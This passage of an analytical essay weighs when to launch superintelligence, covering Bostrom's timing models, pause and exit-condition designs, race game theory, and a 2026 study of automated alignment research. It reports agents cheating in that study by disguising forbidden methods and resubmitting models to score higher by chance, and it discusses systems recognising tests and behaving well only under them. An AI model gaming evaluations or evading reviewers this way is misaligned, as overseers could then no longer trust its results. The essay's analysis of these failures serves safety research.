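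This makes the rate of safety progress the most important number in the model, and nobody knows what it is. Under the model, launching now is best if alignment research is making no progress or if the danger is already small. A long wait is justified only if the danger is large and research can steadily reduce it. Advocates of a ban who say that alignment is nearly hopeless therefore weaken their case on this measure, unless they put the risk close to certainty or include more than the people now alive in the calculation.

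Under the model's rule, the launch happens when risk falls to a set level, not after a fixed wait, so running the model again later would not extend the delay. People who ran it again after three years would start from a lower risk and arrive at the same date. One reader of the paper had worried that each year's population could run the model again and get the same wait, postponing the launch forever.

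### Two assumptions that shorten the wait

The model probably overstates the loss of life in the early years of a delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would mean 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom chose this rate because it gives the right average lifespan. But death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply near the end, and most people now alive are far from the end.

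With the actual death rate of about 0.8 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years in the 10 percent case, instead of 9.4. Twenty years is too long, since the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, so the right answer is somewhere between the two.

Some commenters thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and asked why Bostrom had not used a million. A larger figure would make almost no difference to the waiting model, because once life after the launch is very long, the result depends almost entirely on the chance of reaching it. Even if success made people immortal, the threshold in the 10 percent case would rise only from 18.6 percent to 19.2 percent.

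The wait changes a lot, however, if people would live much shorter lives after the launch. If success gave them 60 years, the wait starting from a 50 percent risk would be 74 years at 1 percent progress, 20 years at 10 percent and 5 years at 50 percent. Most of the case for hurrying therefore depends on a superintelligence curing ageing. Someone who expects it to bring only ordinary medical progress and a lot of wealth should be willing to wait much longer.

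The best wait would also be longer if people found a treatment for ageing without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years for a very safe launch, because no more of them would die in that time than would die in less than ten years today. Several commenters complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he models the speed of safety research in great detail. This is a fair criticism, since money spent on research into ageing would reduce the number of deaths during any later delay. If the years before the launch became more dangerous, for example because weaker AI systems helped people make biological weapons, the best wait would be shorter.

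### Discounting, quality of life and caution

The calculations so far have given every year of life equal value, regardless of when it comes or how good it is. Bostrom changes these assumptions one at a time. The table shows the delays his paper gives for a starting risk of 50 percent, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Assumptions | 1% progress a year | 10% progress a year | 50% progress a year |
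|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of delay | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People are somewhat averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting future years of life makes people wait longer because it reduces the value of success. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as present life, instead of 35 times as much. In the choice between now and never, the break-even risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The higher figure holds only if people value a year of life 1,400 years from now as much as next year.

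Expecting a better life after the launch makes people more eager to launch, but only up to a point. If that life were ten times as good as life now, the wait in the 10 percent case would fall from 6.7 years to 4.1. Making it a thousand times as good would change the wait little further, because people would already care about almost nothing except their chance of reaching it. A large gap in quality can also reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants a much better life to start soon. With life twice as good, raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent shortens the wait in the 10 percent case from 6.7 years to 5.7.

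Risk aversion pushes the launch back again. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests they value their next 40 years more than the 40 after that. Bostrom represents this by raising the amount of life to a power below one, and uses 0.74, a typical value from studies in health economics.

This is a mild form of caution. Somebody with these preferences would accept the gamble if the chance of winning were above 60 percent, and under the most cautious version of the paper's formula the threshold is 64 percent. Many people would surely want much better odds before they bet their lives, so the delays in the table are too short for them.

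Together, the three adjustments barely change the results for the 10 and 50 percent cases. They matter more when progress is slow, switching the answer from launching immediately to waiting 29 years and back again. A small disagreement about how to value the future can therefore determine whether to launch now or wait decades if safety research is slow. If research halves the risk every year, almost any way of valuing the future gives a wait of three or four years.

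### Who bears the cost of delay

The people who die because of a delay are mostly old or ill, while the added safety benefits everyone who survives the wait. Suppose an immediate launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and waiting a year lowers that to 18 percent. With a population of eight billion, the delay prevents an expected 160 million deaths. About 62 million people die during the year. If a successful launch could have saved them all, an immediate launch would have had an 80 percent chance of doing so, and the delay loses an expected 50 million lives. The delay is worthwhile by this count, but the people who die because of it had much less to gain from waiting than a healthy teenager did.

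If the risk starts at 5 percent and falls by a tenth, the same one-year delay prevents 40 million expected deaths but adds 59 million. A delay that makes sense when the risk is high can therefore cause more deaths than it prevents when the risk is lower.

Under the waiting formula, the best launch date for a person depends heavily on how long they expect to live. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, an immediate launch is best for someone who expects to live another five years, and a launch after about four months is best for someone who expects to live another ten. For someone who expects to live another 60, the best launch date is nearly 13 years away, by which time the person who expected to live another ten would have a 72 percent chance of being dead.

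People also care about each other, which softens the conflict. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom points out that they may prefer an earlier one for hers. He guesses that the two effects roughly cancel out.

He also argues that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a launch and more to gain. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. Many policymakers think a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody who is badly off. Giving extra weight to benefits for the poor, the sick and the old would make the best launch date earlier.

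This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer than that adds little. Old people would then lose little by waiting, while an early launch might deprive young people of a normal life, so the best launch date would be much later.

Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue extra years only when they imagine spending them in poor health. He cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 and over said how much of a year in their present condition they would give up to have excellent health for the rest of it. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining months, but it doesn't show that they would value a fifth century of life as much as their first.

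The argument about the poor also assumes they would get the medicine. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves this out of the model. For someone with a one in ten chance of getting the medicine, a successful launch would be worth 176 years on average instead of 1,400. The break-even risk would fall from 97 to 77 percent, and the wait in the 10 percent case would rise from 9.4 years to 11.5. A promise to share the benefits would therefore give poor people a stronger reason to accept an early launch, if they could rely on it.

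### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom is better known for arguing from the impersonal view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he reasoned that humanity could one day support an enormous number of people around other stars, so every year of delay in reaching those stars loses a vast number of possible lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1 percent of a future that lasts a billion years is 10 million years.

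In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström quotes Bostrom's claim, from a 2013 paper, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. For this to be true, the future has to contain at least 10^16 lives, more than a million times as many as there are people today.

The waiting formula can show how much the impersonal view changes the answer. Under this view, humanity's survival is what matters, so *m*₀ becomes the yearly chance of extinction from some other cause. If that chance is 0.1 percent and a successful launch removes it, one should launch once the catastrophe probability falls to 0.001/(*k* + 0.001). The table again assumes that the catastrophe probability starts at 50 percent.

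| Progress a year | Wait, counting existing people | Risk at launch | Wait, counting humanity's survival | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.4 years | 0.1% |

Neither view supports waiting forever, because dangers other than AI would eventually destroy humanity. The higher the yearly chance of this, the shorter the wait would be on the impersonal view. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose work Bostrom cites, uses a related argument to defend faster economic growth. He suggests that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it can build doomsday weapons but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Growing faster might make people safer in the long run, even if it raised the danger for a while.

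Each view has consequences most people would find hard to accept. On the person-affecting view, a launch with a 19 percent chance of ending humanity can be a good bet because it lengthens the lives of people alive now. On the impersonal view, it could be reasonable to let all of those people die to slightly improve the odds for people not yet conceived. Philosophers defend the person-affecting view partly by arguing that never existing harms nobody. Defenders of the impersonal view can reply that most people would consider universal infertility a disaster, even if everyone now alive went on to have a happy life.

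Someone who is unsure which view is right has options other than averaging the two extreme answers. One commenter proposed letting existing people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the 10 percent case, their life expectancy would fall from 910 years to 819, the wait would grow from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch would drop from 19 percent to 6 percent. Even a modest concern for future people can therefore justify roughly doubling the delay.

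### Growth against extinction

The benefits of AI include wealth as well as longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same chance of human extinction every year. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer.

A simple example shows why. Suppose consumption grows by 10 percent a year while the AI runs, the yearly chance of extinction is 1 percent, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Running the AI for another year raises their consumption by 10 percent but exposes them to a 1 percent chance of extinction. This is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which eventually happens because people value survival more, relative to further consumption,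 as they get richer.

If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, people reach that point after 40 years, when they are about 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a risk of about 4 percent. Wealth alone therefore justifies a large risk only if each further doubling remains as valuable as the last.

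According to Bostrom's summary, Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates, because someone who already has everything they want gains little from more income but may still want another healthy decade. Under both models, therefore, a person who doubts that AI will make people live much longer has less reason to hurry.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

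Many critics think Bostrom answers the wrong question. One reader objected in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, by Bostrom's method, earlier generations should have risked everything on tiny chances of immortality. The objection is only partly right, because no earlier generation had a high enough chance of success. If success brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, his simplest model requires at least a 3 percent chance. But the model rules out such gambles only because he chose a comparatively short life expectancy. With a life expectancy of a million years, the required chance would be 0.004 percent.

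Another reader imagined killing 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would think this monstrous, yet average life expectancy would be the same as in Bostrom's gamble, with its 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Killing the 97 percent is arguably better than the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

Bostrom answered that his first model leaves out many things that matter, including fairness, and that killing people at random may be morally different from letting a technology develop. He added that the lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, and that some people object to such inequality even when everyone starts with the same chance. The distinction between killing people and letting a technology develop is reasonable, but it is a weaker defense for a company that knowingly launches a dangerous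 system than for a government that merely fails to stop it.

The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. Several readers feared that a badly aligned AI, or a tyrant with a well-aligned one, might keep people alive in misery. If every catastrophe meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. If one catastrophe in ten were like this and the rest killed everyone, it would be 88 percent. Bostrom points to an error in the other direction, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. People could then tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than the model allows, if the survivors had lives worth living.

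A more basic objection is that people want things besides long and pleasant lives. One commenter mentioned happy children, a world they understand, and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to work out separately what each part implies. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now.

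He admitted that he had left out people's wish for humanity to survive, which he might analyze later. This is a serious omission even on his own terms, because people who already exist have that wish. A person-affecting analysis that counted what people want, as well as how long and how well they live, would have to include it, and the recommended wait would be longer.

Readers disagreed about how strong this wish is. One critic pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on such precautions, and often leave future generations with large debts. Both can be right, since people may care much less about each future person than about themselves and still strongly want humanity to continue.

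Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the trade in the model. He thinks most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Pollsters could test this, but they would also have to tell respondents how long they would probably live otherwise, since people who think of the alternative as safety will answer differently from people who think of it as dying at 80.

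He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself "a kind of deniability clause" by presenting conclusions that favour speed while saying that they follow only from a limited point of view. Bostrom states in the paper that it does not on its own support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire. But some of the paper's most memorable sentences, such as the one comparing superintelligence to surgery, omit the condition that only existing people count. One commenter expected others to quote the surgery comparison without the qualifications, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

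Häggström's strongest objection is that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though he accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. When a commenter made a similar complaint about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that a patient normally makes the final decision and that an analysis of the risks can inform whoever decides. But unlike a patient who chooses surgery, a developer who launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life.

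Defenders of an early launch can answer that a delay also takes something from people without their consent, since a dying patient who would accept the risk may not get the chance. But a delay leaves that patient with an illness they already had, while a failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived for decades. This difference is a good reason to put most of the burden of proof on those who want to launch. It is a weaker reason to delay when waiting would do little to reduce the risk, because the patient would lose the chance of a cure and nobody would be much safer.

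## Checking how the time would be used and when the restriction would end

The rate of safety progress, which these calculations take as given, has to be a net rate, because the danger can also grow during a delay, for example if better algorithms let more developers build a dangerous system. Suppose research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, and other changes then raise the remaining risk by 9 percent. The risk falls by only 1.9 percent a year. Starting from a 50 percent risk, that is too slow to justify any wait under the formula in the last section, even though the research itself is going well.

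People who propose a delay need to explain what researchers would do with the time and how quickly that work would make a launch safer. Nobody has measured that rate directly, so the main positions depend on different guesses about it.

### When safety research goes fastest

Bostrom expects the rate of progress to change a lot over time. He expects moderate progress in Phase 1, before full AGI exists, because researchers can study only weaker systems and theory. Phase 2 begins once developers have a system they could launch. Researchers can then examine it directly, raise its capabilities slowly and use its help, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months (Phase 2a) and fast progress for about a year after that (2b). Once the easier problems are solved, he expects progress to return to roughly its earlier rate for several years (2c) and finally become very slow (2d).

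The table applies invented numbers to this pattern, starting from a risk of 50 percent.

| Phase | Length | Share of the remaining risk removed | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no such system yet | 5 years | 10% a year | 29.5% |
| 2a: first study of the system | 3 months | 40% in total | 17.7% |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 50% in total | 8.9% |
| 2c: slower progress | 4 years | 10% a year | 5.8% |
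| 2d: very slow progress | 10 years | 1% a year | 5.3% |

In this example, the first 15 months with the finished system reduce risk by as many percentage points as the previous five years. A developer that launched as soon as the system was ready would face a 29.5 percent risk. Another year of research before the system was finished would lower that to 26.6 percent, while holding the finished system back for a year would lower it to 10.5 percent. Bostrom would therefore move quickly towards AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. In some of his scenarios, the best choice is to speed up Phase 1 to reach the period of fast progress sooner.

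Bostrom's argument assumes that people can safely keep and study the finished system. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one exists, limits on training alone would come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so the months of fastest learning may also be the most dangerous. Bostrom counts any added danger in those months as a reason to keep the pause short. He also notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, which is too little for it to hold a system back for a year on its own.

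Scher and colleagues recommend preparing for a halt that lasts decades. They think a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk compared with the present race but might not be enough, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. If the treaty allows a long halt, leaders can still decide later that a shorter one will do. They add that unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power would take years to deal with even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

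A long halt below the level of AGI would take place entirely in Phase 1, so it is worthwhile only if research can make good progress without the systems that matter most. If research cut the remaining risk by 10 percent each year, a 50 percent risk would fall to 6 percent after 20 years. At 2 percent a year, it would fall only to 33 percent.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares hope to raise the pace by making people more intelligent. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban. Bostrom, who is critical of them, says they still seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay, and that they suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses guide the transition.

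Such children would need time to grow up, so the halt would have to last at least a generation. If ordinary research removed 1 percent of the remaining risk each year for 25 years, and the new researchers then removed 10 percent a year for 15 years, a 50 percent risk would fall to 8 percent. Forty years of ordinary research would leave it at 33 percent. But at today's death rate, about 1.5 billion people would die in the first 25 years. The plan also assumes that progress is slow because researchers aren't intelligent enough. If Bostrom is right that it is slow mainly because they don't yet have the system, more intelligent researchers would face the same obstacle.

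### What AI agents have achieved in alignment research

AI companies hope to speed up safety research by having AI systems do much of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, reward hacking, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 powered the AI agents.

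Five agents worked on each fault at the same time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests, and the agent tried again. The score multiplied the gains on the tests, so a method scored zero if any one test showed no gain. The agents never saw the test questions, could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and had to leave the small model about as good at mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions as before.

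The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents hadn't been told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they were far from eliminating the faults: in comparisons on sycophancy, the full setup closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This is weak evidence that the agents are better researchers, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

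In 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents did not need a person to choose the direction for them. But all of them had read the same human research and mostly stayed close to it. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one approach based on earlier published work.

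In the experiment most relevant to recursive self-improvement, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training. This is impressive for such a small effort, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the early version's score on that audit, and the released version was not trained for it in the same way. Sonnet 5 is also almost as capable as the model it trained, whereas a superintelligence might be far more capable than whatever was training it.

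None of these figures can serve as the rate of safety progress in Bostrom's formula, because nobody knows how much less likely a catastrophe becomes when measured sycophancy falls. A system could pass tests for all ten faults and still pursue a dangerous goal that no test covers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is rare or unknown. They also did not check whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

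They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A chip can run 336 half-hour experiments in a week, but only one that lasts the whole week.

### Using current models during a pause

If the agents can speed up even part of safety research, a pause that forbids their use would lose some of the research it is meant to allow time for. In the study, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. A ban on automated research would do the most harm to work on faults that can already be measured. It might do little harm to work on faults that nobody can measure yet, because people could still do that work and the agents have not shown that they can help with it.

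A pause that permits this work has to allow some training, because the agents need to test their methods. They could propose methods on inference-only chips but not test them, so governments using such chips would have to set aside some ordinary ones under supervision. They would need few of these, since the 1,601 methods in the study took half an hour each, or about 800 hours of training on a single chip.

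The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave existing models running, and a half-hour run on one chip uses thousands of times less compute than the monitoring threshold. The treaty's limits on research are a bigger obstacle, because it would restrict new methods that make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, and larger permitted runs could use only approved methods. An official might have to decide which of several hundred new training methods make a model more honest and which also make it more powerful. Keeping the work inside monitored facilities would make mistakes easier to correct.

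Scher and colleagues doubt that automated research could make a short pause sufficient. They argue that early AGIs may not be able to solve alignment quickly, that more capable ones would be more dangerous, and that people may be unable to align or control even the early ones. These are good objections to building stronger AI researchers, but much weaker objections to using existing models. The warning that alignment may lag behind capability is also a reason to pause capability research, since even slow safety work narrows the gap when capabilities aren't advancing.

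Even current models need watching. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Some agents tried to disguise forbidden methods so that a reviewer would approve them. None of the cheats ended up among the methods the study reports. But Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases of cheating, so it may have missed cheating that it would not recognise.

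### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause could come too early, leading people to conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal on similar grounds. Before a pause, governments could check whether it would be too early by asking safety researchers which experiments they would run and what they expected to learn. If most of the experiments required a model that did not exist yet, the pause would be premature. During a pause, a sign that it had come too early would be research that solves problems in old models but doesn't help with newer ones.

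Chips and better algorithms could also accumulate during the pause, and developers could use them all at once when it ends. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the same chips would provide 243 times as much effective compute after a five-year pause. If the number of chips also doubled every year, developers would finish the pause with almost 8,000 times the effective compute they started with. The first model trained afterward might then be far more capable than any that people had learned to handle.

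Inspectors could track the danger of a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause by counting chips and testing the small models that developers were still allowed to train. If training runs of the same size produced better models each year, the danger would be growing. The draft treaty would let its council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, and would restrict research that makes chips more useful. A pause without such limits should end in steps, with a cap on the size of the first new training runs.

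A pause may also stop careful developers while others continue. Bostrom fears that the work would move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. If governments exempted national security, the work might move to the military, where the public could see less of it. Observers would notice the shift quickly if developers outside the pause released their models openly, because those models would catch up with the best ones from developers inside it. Secret projects would be harder to notice, though researchers might give them away by ceasing to publish or leaving for exempt employers.

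A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrives, the risk feels immediate and the benefits distant, so people postpone again. This could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent over time. If healthy middle-aged people always made the decision, each generation might prefer to wait a few decades. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but it would not stop a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion from delaying indefinitely.

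The draft treaty would create such a body. The treaty has no end date. Its members would hold a conference every three years, but easing its main provisions would require the whole council to agree, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place by itself. A country that withdrew would have to give up its AI chips or make them unusable. The warning signs that a pause was becoming permanent would be officials postponing a decision without saying what evidence would change their minds, or making the test harder after a system had passed it.

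The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on the kind of pause. When a leading developer pauses because it is far enough ahead to wait, the pause ends as competitors catch up. Bostrom finds this kind relatively attractive, and thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long, especially if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes superintelligence itself. A tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk, because development could not continue anywhere.

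### Five ways to end a restriction

An exit condition can reduce some of these dangers, but each kind has a weakness of its own.

| Exit condition | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Everyone knows when the restriction ends | It ends even if the danger has not fallen |
| Scientific consensus | Experts can weigh every kind of evidence | Nobody has agreed how to measure it |
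| Public consent | The people who bear the risk decide | They may misjudge how large it is |
| Written safety case | Critics can check the argument for a particular system | It needs examiners who can spot a bad argument |
| Capability threshold | Weak and harmless systems can go ahead | It does not show that stronger systems are safe |

Scher and colleagues suggest that a scientific consensus might rest on years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a closely monitored global development project. But experts can hardly agree about methods for a superintelligence if nobody may train systems closer to one. The monitored project could supply the evidence they need, but governments would have to let it start before the consensus was complete.

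A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer of a weak model might show that it lacks the skill to do serious damage. A superintelligence would have that skill, so its developer would need evidence about its goals, which nobody can yet provide. Requiring safety cases would therefore ban superintelligence for now while allowing many weaker systems, and the ban could end without a new law when the science improved. Bostrom thinks such rules might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that regulators would struggle to write precise enough criteria.

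The public may not consent to something that experts consider safe, as with genetically modified crops. People might also accept a risk that experts considered too high because they wanted the medicine AI could help develop. Public consent makes most sense as an additional condition, since people cannot find out what a system will do by voting.

A date can still be useful as a deadline for a decision. If a restriction lapsed after three years unless governments renewed it, they would have to justify each extension, which would make an endless pause less likely. The danger is that the restriction would also lapse if governments were merely too divided to renew it.

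### Why test results are a better guide than a date

Bostrom uses a simple model to show the value of responding to evidence. Developers have a finished system but do not know how dangerous it is. The probability that it causes a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, each equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. They keep working on safety and run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe.

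Suppose they ran one test before doing any more safety work. The system would have a 50 percent chance of passing. Because safer systems pass more often, a pass would lower the average risk from 50 percent to 20 percent, and a failure would raise it to 80 percent. A second pass would lower it to 12 percent and a third to 9 percent, with no safety work between tests.

In Bostrom's model, the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures, rather than launch on a fixed date whatever the results. He finds that testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The gains look small in his results, partly because he assumes that tests are infrequent and insensitive. They disappear if the people in charge will launch, or refuse to launch, regardless of the results.

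The tests are good at identifying terrible systems but usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The safer system passes nine tests out of ten and the more dangerous one passes eight. Telling them apart with 95 percent reliability would take about 130 independent tests, but in the model, safety work halves the risk in the time it takes to run about three tests. With eight billion people alive, the difference in risk between the two systems amounts to 800 million expected deaths. For a system in this range, the decision would depend mostly on how dangerous people thought it was before testing and how quickly they expected further work to help. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 percent, they would need about 300 passes in a row.

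Real tests could be much less informative, because a capable system may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose the three most dangerous types in the model behaved well enough under test to pass 90 percent of the time. A pass would then lower the average risk only from 50 percent to 49 percent, and a rule that relied on the test would be little better than a fixed end date.

Developers could also weaken a good test by repeating it. A system with an 80 percent risk passes one test in five, but has an 89 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The agents in the August study found this method on their own, and 26 of the 39 cheats involved resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Regulators could prevent this by registering every test in advance and counting all the results. Chen and colleagues similarly made their agents describe each method before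 anyone knew how well it worked.

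## Checking who would comply and who would gain power

A good exit condition achieves nothing if a government breaks the restriction before anyone meets the condition. The hardest case is two rival states that could each build a superintelligence. Whether they keep an agreement depends on what each expects to gain by winning, what it would lose in a catastrophe, and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

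### What a state gains by racing

Let *V* be the gain from winning, *D* the loss from a catastrophe and *p* the chance that racing causes one. If both states abstain, neither gains or loses anything. A state that races alone can expect (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, which is positive only if

*p* < *V*/(*V* + *D*).

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A government that estimates the risk at 5 percent will race whatever its rival does, while one that estimates it at 20 percent would rather not race if its rival doesn't.

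If the rival is already racing, abstaining no longer prevents the catastrophe, so a state might as well try to win if *p* stays the same. The table shows the payoffs when *V* is 10, *D* is 90 and *p* is 20 percent, assuming that each state has an even chance of winning if both race and that losing does no harm in itself.

| | Rival races | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| State races | Both −14 | State −10, rival −18 |
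| State abstains | State −18, rival −10 | Both 0 |

Each state does best by copying the other, so a joint moratorium and a race are both stable. Both states prefer the moratorium, but each will keep to it only if it is sure enough that the other will too.

The greater the danger, the less sure a state has to be that its rival will abstain. With these numbers, where *p* is 20 percent, it should abstain if it thinks there is at least a 29 percent chance that its rival will. If *p* were 12 percent, just above the threshold, it would need 69 percent, and if *p* were 50 percent, only 6 percent. Each side would need near-certainty about the other only if the risk were close to the threshold or if losing the race would itself be a disaster, although people who doubt that a treaty could work often assume that near-certainty is always needed. If losing were as bad as winning is good, the required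 confidence in the 20 percent case would rise from 29 to 44 percent.

The argument that a state must race because its rival is racing also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but two racers may both hurry. If the second state's entry raised the risk from 20 percent to more than about 24 percent, that state would do better to stay out even while its rival raced.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk, *p*. If one of them thinks it is 5 percent, no inspection regime will make that government abstain, since it expects to gain by racing while the other abstains. The governments therefore need evidence they both believe about the danger as much as they need evidence about compliance.

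### A model in which a state that pauses can still win

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

In their model, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and both sides lose *C* if there is a catastrophe. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while a pausing state that wins never does. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but by less when there is more uncertainty (σ) about how to build a superintelligence.

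A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*L* − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*L* − 1.

Here *B* is 0.15/σ, and *L* is the state's chance of losing if both sides do the same thing. The table applies these formulas to some examples.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses, once *C* is above | Pauses even if its rival races, once *C* is above |
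|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

For equal rivals in the top row, a race is the only stable outcome if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a race and a joint pause are both stable, as in the simpler model. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. In the table, when one state has a large lead and *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

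These thresholds are much lower than those of the simpler model, in which a 15 percent risk deters a state from racing alone only if a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The main reason is that a state gives up little by pausing in the paper's model. If both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe, so two equal states each have a 50 percent chance of winning. Even a state that pauses while its equal rival races has an 18 percent chance of winning, and because it would win safely, its pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12. If a pausing state could never win, pausing against a racing rival would never be the better choice under the same equations, however bad the catastrophe.

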